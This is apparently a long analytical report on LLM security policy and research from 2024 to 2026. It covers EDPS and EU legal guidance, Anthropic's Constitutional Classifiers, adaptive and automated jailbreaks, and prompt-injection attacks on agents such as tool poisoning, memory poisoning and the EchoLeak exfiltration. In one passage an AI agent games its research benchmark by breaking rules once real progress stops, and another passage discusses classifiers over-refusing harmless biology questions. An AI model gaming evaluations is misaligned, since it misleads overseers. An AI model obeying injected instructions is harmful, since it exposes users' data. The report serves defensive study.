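In a chapter on scalable oversight, which uses AI systems to help supervise other AI systems, the EDPS said it expected users to keep finding ways to trick LLMs into revealing confidential information or producing harmful text. A developer can respond by retraining the model, but must first write new prompts and collect judgements of the answers. Anyone who knows the trick can use it until the new version is ready.

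The EDPS compared this to urgent software updates. It suggested that AI-generated feedback could shorten the delay, because training with human feedback typically needs tens of thousands of judgements. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, people write a list of principles and the model uses them to criticise and revise its own answers. The EDPS also warned that a model used as a judge could pass on its own biases, and that any error could have serious effects when the method is used at scale.

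Faster retraining is useful, but comparing it to software updates makes it look more effective than it is. A good software update removes a particular flaw, while safety training makes certain answers less likely, and a slightly different prompt may bring them back, as the typing errors did with GPT-3.5. Copies of open models that people have already downloaded may never be fixed.

### How the assessment has held up

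The EDPS was right that the forms of attack would change. Best-of-N jailbreaking appeared later in 2024, and researchers extracted nearly whole novels from commercial models in 2025. Still, the statement was so general that almost any new attack would have confirmed it. It gave institutions a reason to keep reviewing security measures but little help in deciding which attacks to prepare for.

The more specific warnings are more informative, and later evidence supports several of them. Prompt injection was still first on OWASP's list of LLM risks in August 2026. The EDPS was worried about leaks, and the *PoisonedRAG* attack adds the problem of false information. Liu and colleagues used fine-tuning to bring back memorised books, which supports the EDPS's doubts about whether developers can prove that data has gone.

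The EDPS called for extreme caution because information was lacking. Much more information is now available, and the case for caution is at least as strong. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has since given a different reason for caution, arguing that the risk of prompt injection will remain, so more research may not remove it.

The EDPS's advice to use trusted data was sensible but incomplete. The EDPS mentioned unreliable training data without saying that someone might corrupt it deliberately. An attacker can poison even a trusted source, as Carlini and colleagues showed for Wikipedia in 2023. An institution that buys a finished model also can't choose the model's pre-training data. The advice is most practical for fine-tuning examples and document stores, because the institution has much more control over them.

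The orientations do not discuss model theft. A data protection authority may have less reason to do so than a company with a valuable product, but a stolen model can also expose personal data. A thief can query a private copy without rate limits or monitoring.

The most important omission is the risk that an outsider could take control of an autonomous agent. In June 2024, the EDPS mentioned agents only in its answer on automated decisions, where it stressed a person's right to human intervention. Greshake and colleagues had already taken control of a mock email assistant in 2023. The omission is understandable because most institutions had no such assistant in 2024, but the evidence was available.

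### What changed in 2025

The EDPS published a second version of the orientations on October 28, 2025, almost five months later than planned. Malta's data protection authority (IDPC) announced the update in *EDPS unveils revised Guidance on Generative AI* (2025), linking it to fast-moving technology and the evolving challenges of generative AI. The EDPS's *Generative AI and the EUDPR* (2025) added sections on the legal roles of the parties involved and on limiting the purposes for which they use data. The security section lists the same three weaknesses, definitions and recommended measures as in 2024, and differs only in a reworded footnote on RAG.

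Elsewhere in the revision, the EDPS wrote that an institution that must erase someone's data does not have to alter a model trained on it unless the model contains the data or someone can use the model to infer it. This made extraction attacks more important legally, because if an attack can recover the data from a model, deleting the data from the training set may not be enough.

In one new example, an institution's chatbot gives false information about a person's employment history. The institution can't trace the error's source, so it instructs the model not to repeat the false statement. This may be a reasonable correction for ordinary users. But if the instruction is in the system prompt, it has the same weaknesses as other warnings there. Someone could get around it or make the chatbot reveal it, along with the person's name.

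#### More attacks, but in a different document

Two weeks later, the EDPS's *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2025), written for technical staff, addressed several of the missing attacks. It distinguishes between model inversion, membership inference and regurgitation, in which a model reproduces training data word for word. It also covers data poisoning, model poisoning and model theft. But its section on security does not mention prompt injection or jailbreaks, so a reader needs both documents to get a reasonably complete list.

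The table shows which attacks each document covers. For the orientations and the risk guidance, it refers only to the sections on security.

| Attack | EDPS orientations, 2024 and 2025 | EDPS technology report, 2024 | EDPS risk guidance, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Named, without separating direct from indirect | Hidden instructions in web pages | Not named |
| Jailbreak | Named | Users tricking models | Not named |
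| Training-data extraction | Within "model inversion" | Named | Named as regurgitation |
| Membership inference | Not named | In the chapter on unlearning | Named and explained |
| Poisoning | Only advice to use trusted data | Not discussed | Data and model poisoning |
| Model theft | Not named | Not discussed | Mentioned briefly |

The guidance uses a standard formula for assessing risk:

risk = likelihood × impact

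The EDPS left institutions to estimate both factors, because they depend on the system and how people use it. Likelihood is hard to estimate when an attacker can keep trying. A useful estimate would have to state how many attempts the attacker can make and whether the attacker can adapt.

The EDPS suggested keeping personal data out of a model's answers by collecting less of it, replacing exact details with broader categories, adding noise and training partly on artificial data. These measures mostly suit an institution that trains its own model. An institution that buys a finished model can't remove details such as street addresses from the training data, so the EDPS recommended asking the provider for documents about that data, the tests and the measures that protected the model's integrity.

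The section describes differential privacy as adding controlled randomness to training data, whereas LLM researchers usually add it to the weight updates. More importantly, it doesn't tell institutions to ask for the value of ε or the definition of a record.

The EDPS also recommended MemFree decoding, which checks text as a model generates it and blocks exact copies of training data. In a footnote, it cites a 2023 paper by Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*. As the title suggests, blocking exact copies doesn't protect the information in them. A model that can't reproduce the sentence "Anna Berg lives at 12 Mill Lane" may still give her address when asked. MemFree decoding also needs an index of the training data, which a customer usually doesn't have.

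The EDPS advised protecting models accessed through an API with strong authentication, limits on each user's access, encryption, logging, security audits and a cap on the number of requests. These ordinary security measures are worth having, though a cap on requests does little against a poisoned document.

#### Agents and coding assistants

In its next technology report, the *TechSonar Report 2025-2026* (2025), the EDPS warned that agents on phones and computers may need extensive access to the data stored there. This could let attackers obtain personal data through prompt injection and jailbreaks. The EDPS was especially concerned about agents built into an operating system, which users might not be able to decline. It also listed long-term memory, data sharing between agents and unclear responsibility as privacy problems, but mostly didn't consider how an attacker might exploit them.

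The EDPS distinguished simple agents from "agentic AI", in which several agents work together towards larger goals. It wrote that nobody had yet successfully implemented genuinely autonomous systems that could manage complex business processes. That view soon became outdated, but the security warning applies to simple agents too, because one with access to a mailbox is already worth attacking.

In the chapter on coding assistants, the EDPS noted several incidents in which attackers had compromised such tools to insert malicious code. It recommended having trained reviewers check the code before use and giving them enough time to do so. Another chapter covers confidential computing, which uses protected areas of a processor to shield data from others, including the computer's owner. This could help prevent theft of a model's weights from a rented server. It can't stop prompt injection, because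 the malicious text enters the protected area as part of the model's normal input.

### When a model counts as anonymous

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) gave attacks a more definite legal role in December 2024, when it adopted Opinion 28/2024 at the request of the Irish data protection authority. According to an EDPB announcement, the opinion covers when a model counts as anonymous, whether a developer can rely on "legitimate interest" to train or use one, and what follows if the developer used personal data unlawfully.

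The question of anonymity matters because the GDPR applies only to personal data. Slides from the Board's secretariat, which the EDPB (2025) presented at a webinar, summarise the test. A model can be anonymous if it is very unlikely that anyone could

1. extract personal data used to create the model directly from it, or
2. obtain such data from the model through queries.

A developer who claims that a model is anonymous needs evidence. The EDPB (2024) listed examples, including measures to limit the personal data collected, make people harder to identify and prevent extraction, as well as "state of the art resistance to attacks". The list is neither compulsory nor complete. The slides list membership and attribute inference, exfiltration, regurgitation, model inversion and reconstruction as attacks to test against. Mondaq's *Unwrapping the EDPB's Guidance on AI Models and Data Protection*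 explains that authorities must assess each case individually and that the likelihood of extraction must be "insignificant".

In June 2024, the EDPS advised institutions to ask about a supplier's controls if the supplier claimed to process no personal data. The Board's guidance is more useful because it describes what a convincing answer might contain. It also makes a model's legal status depend partly on the quality of the attacks used to test it. A developer who had tested ChatGPT only with random snippets, and not with the word-repetition attack, could have sincerely but wrongly claimed that the model was anonymous.

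The Board set no numerical threshold, and a low success rate per query would not show that a model is anonymous, since an attacker can send many queries. As new attacks appear, a model that seemed anonymous one year could fail a better test the next, even though its weights had not changed. If the developer had already published the weights, other people would have copies.

### Legal duties to resist attacks

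Article 33 of Regulation 2018/1725 requires EU institutions to protect personal data with technical and organisational measures that provide a level of security appropriate to the risk, whatever technology they use. Two articles of the AI Act add more specific duties for different kinds of system.

Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be able to resist outsiders who try to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, this includes measures against data poisoning, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. The list uses the vocabulary of research on image classifiers and doesn't mention prompt injection or jailbreaks. However, it describes adversarial examples as inputs designed to cause a model to "make a mistake", which could reasonably include a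 hidden instruction in a CV.

Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Their providers must carry out and document adversarial testing, track and report serious incidents, and adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure. The last duty addresses theft of the model's weights, a threat the EDPS left out in 2024. The article requires evaluation methods that reflect the state of the art but doesn't explicitly require adaptive tests.

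The duties in Article 55 have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Article 15 was also due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as National Law Review reported. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems in listed areas such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 to systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates. Until December 2027, an EU institution that screens applications with an LLM therefore has to rely mainly on the general duty in Article 33 in deciding how much protection it needs against a manipulated CV.

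## 2025 and 2026: stronger safeguards and adaptive tests of them

Most defences of 2023 and 2024 failed once attackers changed their methods. At the start of 2025, Anthropic published a safeguard that had withstood thousands of hours of attacks by people competing for cash prizes. Over the following year, researchers tested it and many other defences with attacks tailored to each. By February 2026, a program could get past Anthropic's safeguard for a few hundred dollars, although developing the program had taken months.

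### Constitutional Classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to stop universal jailbreaks on the narrow subject of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They reasoned that someone without scientific training would need correct, detailed answers to many questions in a row, and couldn't tell a wrong answer from a right one. A jailbreak that works on only one question gives such a person little help. The researchers therefore accepted that some attacks would succeed, and concentrated on stopping those that would work reliably on most questions.

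The defence uses two guard classifiers, one to check the user's prompt and one to check the model's answer as the model writes it. Both are LLMs that Anthropic trained only for this task, using a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to allow and what to block. In the example from Anthropic's summary of the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the list allows recipes for mustard and forbids recipes for mustard gas.

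Anthropic used the list to generate training data. A model without safety training wrote questions for every category, along with harmless and harmful answers. Software then translated and paraphrased these examples and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks, and another model invented new attacks. Anthropic also trained the classifiers on ordinary queries so they would learn what not to block. If a new danger appears, the developer can add it to the list and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks.

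Users see an answer as it appears, so the output classifier has to judge it before it is complete. After each token, the classifier estimates

pₜ = P(the whole answer is harmful | its first t tokens)

and the software stops the answer if pₜ passes a threshold. Since a stopped answer can't restart, the highest estimate so far decides the outcome. The training took account of this by using the score

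sₜ = (1 − ω) · pₜ + ω · max(p₁, …, pₜ)

and raising ω gradually from 0 to 1. Using only the maximum from the beginning could have made training unstable, because a single token in each answer would then have determined how the weights changed.

The two classifiers partly make up for each other's weaknesses. The output classifier works however the prompt is worded, so it can catch answers to many-shot prompts and prompts with GCG suffixes. A user might evade it by having the model answer in a code, so Anthropic trained the input classifier to block prompts that try to set one up.

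### Two months of attacks and a public contest

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype safeguard for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It told them how the prototype worked and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 people actively took part over two months. Sharma and colleagues estimate that these participants spent a total of 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Participants tried to get the model to answer ten forbidden questions. An answer counted as a success if it contained at least half as much of the relevant detail as an unguarded model's answer.

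None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions. When the researchers required about as much detail as an unguarded model gave, no report succeeded on more than five, and the best participant reached six by combining reports. Many of the higher scores came from exploiting the grading. Some participants made a question so vague that the answer was probably of little use, while others got very long answers that happened to match the grader's checklist. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until the researchers found a software error that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged an answer.

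To show how partial protection could help, Sharma and colleagues modelled a weapon as a series of N steps. In the simplest case, an attacker who gets a detailed answer for each step with probability q gets all of them with probability

qᴺ

If q is 0.6, the best participant's rate, an attacker has about a 0.6% chance of succeeding at all ten steps. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard. It also allows the attacker only one attempt at each step, which favors the defender.

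The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which made it far too strict for normal use. Anthropic then built a more selective version, which increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points (about 19 of 5,000 sampled conversations) and the computation required by 23.7%. The increase in refusals wasn't statistically significant, although it was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. On automated attacks about chemical weapons, the new version cut the success rate per attempt from 86% to 4.4%. The study tested this version only with automated attacks, and did its extensive human testing on the prototype.

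Anthropic began to fill this gap with a public contest from February 3 to 10, 2025. It asked participants to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, and 339 people tried, spending about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got all eight answers in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline. The successful methods included codes, role-play, prompt injection and harmless words standing in for dangerous ones.

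The contest was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged, though in normal use it could investigate people who kept triggering them and update the system. But a real attacker could keep trying for much longer than a week.

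### The January 2026 version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that got past the original pair of classifiers. Both can be illustrated with the earlier example of a book-club chatbot that must never name the murderer. In a reconstruction attack, a user scatters pieces of the question through a long, harmless text and has the chatbot put them together, so the input classifier finds no forbidden question. In an obfuscation attack, the user has the chatbot refer to each character as a flower, so the output classifier, which checks only the answer, doesn't find the murderer's name.

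Such disguises also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions when they were undisguised, but only 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that combined these techniques. The difference between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy even less.

Anthropic addressed this with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the prompt. This made the flower code much easier to spot but took 50% more computation than the original pair. The researchers reduced the computation by adding a smaller classifier that screens all traffic and passes about 10% of it to the larger one. The smaller classifier can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because the conversations it flags only get a second check.

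In the final version, a linear probe does the first screening. It uses the vector hₜ of internal activity that the guarded model has already computed for token t, and calculates

pₜ = σ(w · hₜ + b)

where training sets w and b, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. This is extremely cheap. For an open model with 27 billion weights, such a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion.

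Two changes to the training made the probe more accurate. The researchers averaged its scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token couldn't raise an alarm. They also gave more weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. Without this weighting, training would have penalised the probe for treating the harmless opening of a harmful answer as harmless.

The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system then combines their scores. The two tend to make different mistakes, so the combination works better than either alone. The table compares the four designs. A high-risk jailbreak is one that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

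| Design | Computing cost compared with the original design | Red-teaming queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

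The evidence that the final design lowers costs is much stronger than the evidence that it improves security. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it, and none found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. They found one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 queries, but that many queries would have produced only about 3.7 at the original design's rate and about 1.7 at the two-classifier cascade's rate. The result is therefore weak evidence that the final design is safer than the cascade.

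The results also depend on who took part. Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the cascade, but Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Outside experts could also find one for the final design.

Two of the study's headline comparisons also depend on the choice of baseline. The 40-fold saving in computing cost is relative to the exchange classifier; relative to the original design, it is about 29-fold. The study contrasts the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but its own updated version of the original design had a rate of only 0.073%, so most of that improvement came from something other than the new architecture.

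### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

Few defences have had this much human testing. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, examined twelve others. Most of the designers had reported attack success rates close to zero, but they had tested their defences with fixed lists of old attacks or with general-purpose searches not adapted to the defence. As in the work on image classifiers, adaptive attacks succeeded far more often.

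The researchers used four kinds of attacker. The first was GCG, the gradient search, which they tried on only one defence because they consider such methods unreliable for text. The second was an LLM trained by reinforcement learning. In each of 32 sessions, it proposed an attack, received the response and a score, and tried again up to five times. Training then reinforced whatever had worked. The third was a search in which one LLM rewrote the most promising attempts and another criticised the results. The fourth was a group of more than 500 people in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

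The table gives the best result from the automated attacks, by the measure that suited each defence.

| Group | Defence | How it works | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Marks trusted text with delimiters | Over 95% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | Adds a protective prompt found by automated search | 98% |
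| Training | Circuit Breakers | Disrupts the internal activity behind harmful answers | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | Trains the model on examples of injections | 100% |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist injections, including in agents | 96% |
| Filtering | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Use a separate model to detect attacks | Over 90% each |
| Filtering | PIGuard | Uses a separate model to detect attacks | 71% |
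| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input stops a model from repeating a secret word | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| Secret knowledge | MELON | Runs an agent again without the user's request and compares its tool calls | 95% |

Prompt Sandwiching reminds a model of the user's task, so the search succeeded with injections that presented the malicious action as a step needed to complete that task. Models trained to resist injections often obeyed text that imitated a system message. The filters missed injections that looked like ordinary office notes, and making them stricter would have blocked more harmless text.

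MELON runs an agent a second time with only the task of summarising what its tools returned, and flags the agent if it makes the same tool calls in both runs. The search had a 76% success rate without any information about MELON. With full knowledge of the defence, the search found text that gave the model different instructions in each run, and the success rate rose to 95%.

People succeeded in every scenario they attempted. In the subset of scenarios that both people and the automated search attacked, people broke 100% and the search broke 69%. A scenario counted as broken if any participant succeeded, so the result doesn't mean that a typical person would outperform the search.

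The study doesn't rank the defences, because the researchers followed each design's original tests, which used different tasks and models. It also doesn't measure how much work an attacker needs. Nasr and colleagues deliberately allowed large amounts of computing, so a defence that made attackers use 100 times as much could get the same score as one that did nothing. They say that filters can still stop unsophisticated attackers. The study shows that the original tests were poor evidence of security, but it can't show that no defence will work.

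The twelve defenses in the study did not include Constitutional Classifiers. Four of the twelve were filters, and the researchers tested them all against prompt injection. Three were small classifiers trained on known attacks, and the design of the fourth, Model Armor, is secret. Prompt injection may be a harder problem than the one Anthropic built its classifiers to solve, because injected instructions are often harmless in themselves.

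### Universal jailbreaks in every system tested

By December 2025, when the UK AI Security Institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its experts had found universal jailbreaks in every commercial system they tested. The answers they obtained with these jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

The Institute measured how long an expert took to find a universal jailbreak for questions about biological misuse in two leading models released six months apart. The first took 10 minutes because a publicly known method worked, while the second took more than seven hours and required a new method. The time rose about 40-fold, but seven hours is still only one working day, and two models are too few to establish a trend.

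The figure also depends on who is attacking. The Institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts. When it tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, it had advantages that an ordinary attacker would not have: access to unreleased prototypes, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, and the reasoning of the internal safety monitors. OpenAI also switched off some protections so that the testers could examine others separately.

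The improvement was also uneven. Simple, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. A model that withstood hours of attempts to get answers about biological weapons could be much easier to break on another subject, because companies often build extra classifiers for only the most dangerous topics. Open-weight models remained easy to attack because users can readily remove their safeguards.

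More capable models were not reliably more resistant to attack. The UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks from a public contest. In a linear fit, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The Institute attributes most of the variation to how much effort a company puts into its safeguards. A more capable model can be easier to attack if it understands a language or code that its guard classifier doesn't, as Wei and colleagues had warned in 2023.

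The Institute argues that imperfect safeguards are still worthwhile because they delay misuse. The cost of building a model with a given ability falls quickly, so dangerous abilities will eventually appear in systems with weak protection. If the first models with those abilities are hard to misuse, governments and others have longer to prepare. For this to work, breaking the safeguards must remain difficult for most people, though not impossible, until those preparations are complete.

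### Boundary Point Jailbreaking

By late 2025, human attackers had occasionally broken the strongest classifiers, but published automated attacks had not. Many automated methods rely on detailed feedback, such as the confidence scores that Nasr and colleagues' search received from each filter it attacked. Commercial systems, however, usually reveal only whether they have blocked a request.

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, February 2026) showed that this single bit of information, blocked or not blocked, can be enough. The attack program builds up a string of text that, placed before a harmful question, stops the classifier from flagging the exchange. A string developed on one question also worked on others, which made it a universal jailbreak. Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they knew of no earlier fully automated attack that had done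 this against these classifiers.

The researchers attacked the Constitutional Classifiers guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the input classifier guarding GPT-5. They then graded answers to new questions about biological misuse by how many of the expected technical details each answer contained.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Queries used to develop the attack | 660,000 | 800,000 |
| Cost of those queries | $330 | $210 |
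| Average score without the attack | 0% | 0% |
| Average score with the attack | 25.5% | 75.6% |
| Best score within 50 queries per question | 39.9% | 94.3% |

Simple follow-up prompting raised the average for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 68% and the best score to 80.4%. The averages leave out empty answers, so they overstate what a single attempt would produce. The two companies' results aren't directly comparable, because the researchers used different questions for each.

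Davies and colleagues describe several limits to their result. The method took months to develop, and the prices in the table cover only the queries. It defeats the classifier but not the model's own refusals, so they used a simple human-written jailbreak for those. They also withheld important details, and experienced engineers who tried to recreate the attack from the public description found that it needed substantial further research. Anthropic designed its classifiers mainly to stop less skilled people, who would struggle to do such research.

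The researchers ran the attack from accounts that the companies had exempted from bans. An ordinary account that triggered as many warnings would probably have lost access long before the search finished. The researchers told both companies about the attack at least six weeks before publication, and both companies reproduced it and began working on countermeasures.

The test on Claude used the classifiers that Anthropic was running on November 27, 2025. Anthropic began trying the cheaper, probe-based system on live traffic four days later, so the test probably didn't include it. However, Davies and colleagues believe that the attack exploits a basic property of classifiers, and that checking exchanges individually is unlikely to stop it completely.

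### Watching patterns across many queries

The attack's weakness is that it needs hundreds of thousands of queries, many of which the classifier flags. Davies and colleagues therefore recommend batch-level monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many queries. A defender who does this can tolerate some individual failures if the monitoring detects the attacker during the search for them.

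A rough calculation shows why this can work. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless queries, and the company reviews any account that collects ten flags. An ordinary user who sends 1,000 queries would get 0.5 flags on average, and if the errors are independent, the chance of reaching ten is less than one in a billion. An attacker whose queries trigger the classifier half the time would reach ten after about 20 queries. In practice, errors aren't independent. A chemist may ask similar questions all day and trigger the classifier repeatedly, so someone has to check whether the account belongs to an attacker.

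An attacker can also spread the work over many accounts. If the company flags half of 660,000 queries and closes each account after 50 flags, the attack needs 6,600 accounts. That would deter most individuals but not a large organisation, since the distillation campaigns Anthropic reported involved far more accounts. The company therefore has to link the accounts, perhaps from similarities in their prompts, timing or payments.

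Companies have started to use information from more than one exchange. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it improved its safeguards' ability to use context from several conversations, and it applies stricter rules to accounts it considers high-risk. This type of monitoring reduces privacy, because a company has to keep queries in order to compare them. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, customers have to accept 30 days of data retention to use Claude Fable 5.

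Monitoring also cannot detect a search that an attacker runs on a private copy of an open model. If the resulting attack transfers to the targeted closed model, the company that runs it sees only the finished attack.

### AI agents that design attacks

Davies and colleagues needed months to invent their method, but AI agents can now do some of this research. In *Claudini* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new versions of GCG-style search algorithms. The agent started with more than 30 published methods and their results. In each round, it wrote a new algorithm, tested it within a fixed computing budget and used the result to decide what to try next.

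One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open guard classifier from OpenAI. The agent developed its algorithms on one harmful request, and the researchers tested them on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best new algorithm got 80% of these past the classifier, compared with 48% for the best existing one.

The agent also produced an algorithm that made Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained with one of the twelve defences, obey an injected instruction in all 50 test cases. The best existing method succeeded in 82% of cases, even after automated tuning. The agent had never worked on that model or on prompt injection. It had developed the algorithm by making three smaller models print random tokens, so it had apparently found a better general search method.

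Most of the progress came from combining and adjusting known techniques. When the agent started with only GCG and internet access, its best result was much worse. In one run, it began to cheat after it stopped finding legitimate improvements, for example by making the suffix longer than the rules allowed and picking random starting points that happened to score well. This improved its score in training but not on new requests. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, did about as well as Claude in a similar test, so a single company could not prevent this kind of research by making its own model refuse.

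The algorithms need access to a model's gradients, so they can be used only on open models or by developers testing their own. *AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) used an agent in a similar way with only black-box access. The agent edited a program that writes jailbreak prompts, ran it against several models and kept any change that improved a combined score for success and variety. Three models from different companies judged which attacks had worked.

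The researchers tested the resulting prompts on models that had not been used to develop them. The average success rate per prompt was 17 percentage points higher than for the best existing collection. Producing two sets of 200 prompts cost $116 and took about 15 hours. Attacks succeeded more often when the agent could change more of the program. In the later rounds of a test on GPT-4.1, the success rate was 79% when the agent could rewrite the whole program, 64% when it could add only templates and settings, and 46% when it could change only numerical settings.

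Gautam and colleagues had to revise the grading rules to make these figures meaningful. Under the first set of rules, when the judges called an answer harmful, people agreed only 66.5% of the time. Agreement rose to 91.3% under new rules that asked whether an answer would actually help someone do harm.

*Claudini* argues that any new defence should at least survive attacks designed by an agent. This is a sensible minimum, since using an agent makes adaptive testing practical for almost any research group. It is not sufficient, because in the study of twelve defences people still found attacks that the automated search missed. Once published, the agent's prompts also become another static test, so a developer learns more by running the agent again on each new defence.

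### What developers report about newer models

Developers describe their safety tests in system cards, which they publish with new models. In the card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says the model is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in longer tasks. The company checked that jailbreaks from earlier testing no longer worked and ran new automated attacks. In separate jailbreak tests about cyberattacks, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for its predecessor. The company also reports fewer refusals of harmless requests.

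These are large improvements, but a refusal rate on a developer's own tests doesn't show how long an expert would need to find a universal jailbreak. The Institute's measure, hours of expert work, would be more useful to someone deciding how much to rely on a safeguard.

Anthropic reported that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.1. This claim is narrower than saying the model has no universal jailbreak, and its meaning depends on how Anthropic defines "critical severity". The company has published an early draft of a scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is, which could make reports easier to compare if other companies adopted it.

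A hacker announced a jailbreak of Fable 5 soon after its launch, and Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real one, as reported in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. The dispute showed the need for an agreed definition of what an attack must achieve. Without one, both sides can describe the same output accurately and still disagree about whether the safeguard failed.

False refusals also remain a problem. Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is better at cyberattacks, and acknowledges that the classifiers still block some harmless requests. They block fewer than Fable 5's classifiers did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. Mowshowitz complained that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions made Fable 5 hand the conversation to an older model, Opus 4.8. The 0.05% refusal rate that Cunningham and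 colleagues measured is an average over all traffic, so it is little help in estimating how often a biologist or a security researcher gets blocked.

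## 2025 and 2026: attacks on AI agents

An AI agent may send an email or pay a bill before it writes its answer, so a filter on the answer can act too late. The same filter can stop most of the harm from a chatbot, because the answer is all the chatbot produces. As companies connected agents to mailboxes, source code and payment accounts, researchers found ways to hijack them, and by 2026 attackers were planting instructions for agents on public websites.

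### What tools, memory and other agents add

The model's input grows each time an agent uses a tool. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, write the input at step t as

Hₜ = (s, u, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)

Here, s is the system prompt, u is the user's task, each a is an agent action, and each o is a tool output. An indirect prompt injection arrives in one of the o terms and stays in the input at every subsequent step, so an agent that ignores it at first may still obey it later.

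Every tool is another source of such text, and an attacker may control the tool itself. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking models to outside software. An MCP server describes its tools in plain language, and the model reads the descriptions. According to SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026), researchers at Invariant Labs demonstrated a malicious MCP server in April 2025. It offered a random fact each day, then changed its description to make the agent send the user's WhatsApp messages to an attacker's number. The agent used the real WhatsApp tool, which the user had already approved, so requiring approval for each new tool would not have prevented the theft.

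An attack that poisons an agent's memory can keep working after the conversation ends. In MINJA, one of 116 attacks in the September 2026 survey by Mia and colleagues, the attacker only sends the agent ordinary queries. The agent saves poisoned content from them and retrieves it during a later task. An investigator who reads only the later conversation may not find where the poisoned content came from. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four research teams had broken agents in four different ways within ten days, one of them through poisoned memory.

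Agents can also infect each other. Mia and colleagues describe an attack, Agent Smith, that spreads through messages between agents, although they assume the agents meet in random pairs.

An attacker can combine actions that are harmless individually. An AI office assistant may need to open a customer list for one task and upload a file to a website for another. An attacker can leak the list by getting the assistant to open it and then upload it.

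### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a way to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using an employee's emails and files. They called the attack EchoLeak. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs how it worked.

An attacker sends an employee an email with instructions for Copilot. Later the employee asks Copilot a question about work, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents. The instructions make Copilot write an answer containing an image link with confidential details in its web address. When the answer appears, the employee's software tries to load the image without the employee clicking on anything, and this request delivers the details to the attacker.

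Microsoft had several safeguards against this kind of theft, and the attack had to get past all of them.

| Safeguard | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| A classifier that looked for injected instructions | The email read like a normal request to its human recipient |
| A filter that removed outside links from answers | It missed a less common way of writing a link |
| A browser rule against loading images from unapproved sites | An approved Microsoft service fetched the attacker's address on the browser's behalf |

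The email also told Copilot not to mention it, so the employee would have seen only what looked like a broken image.

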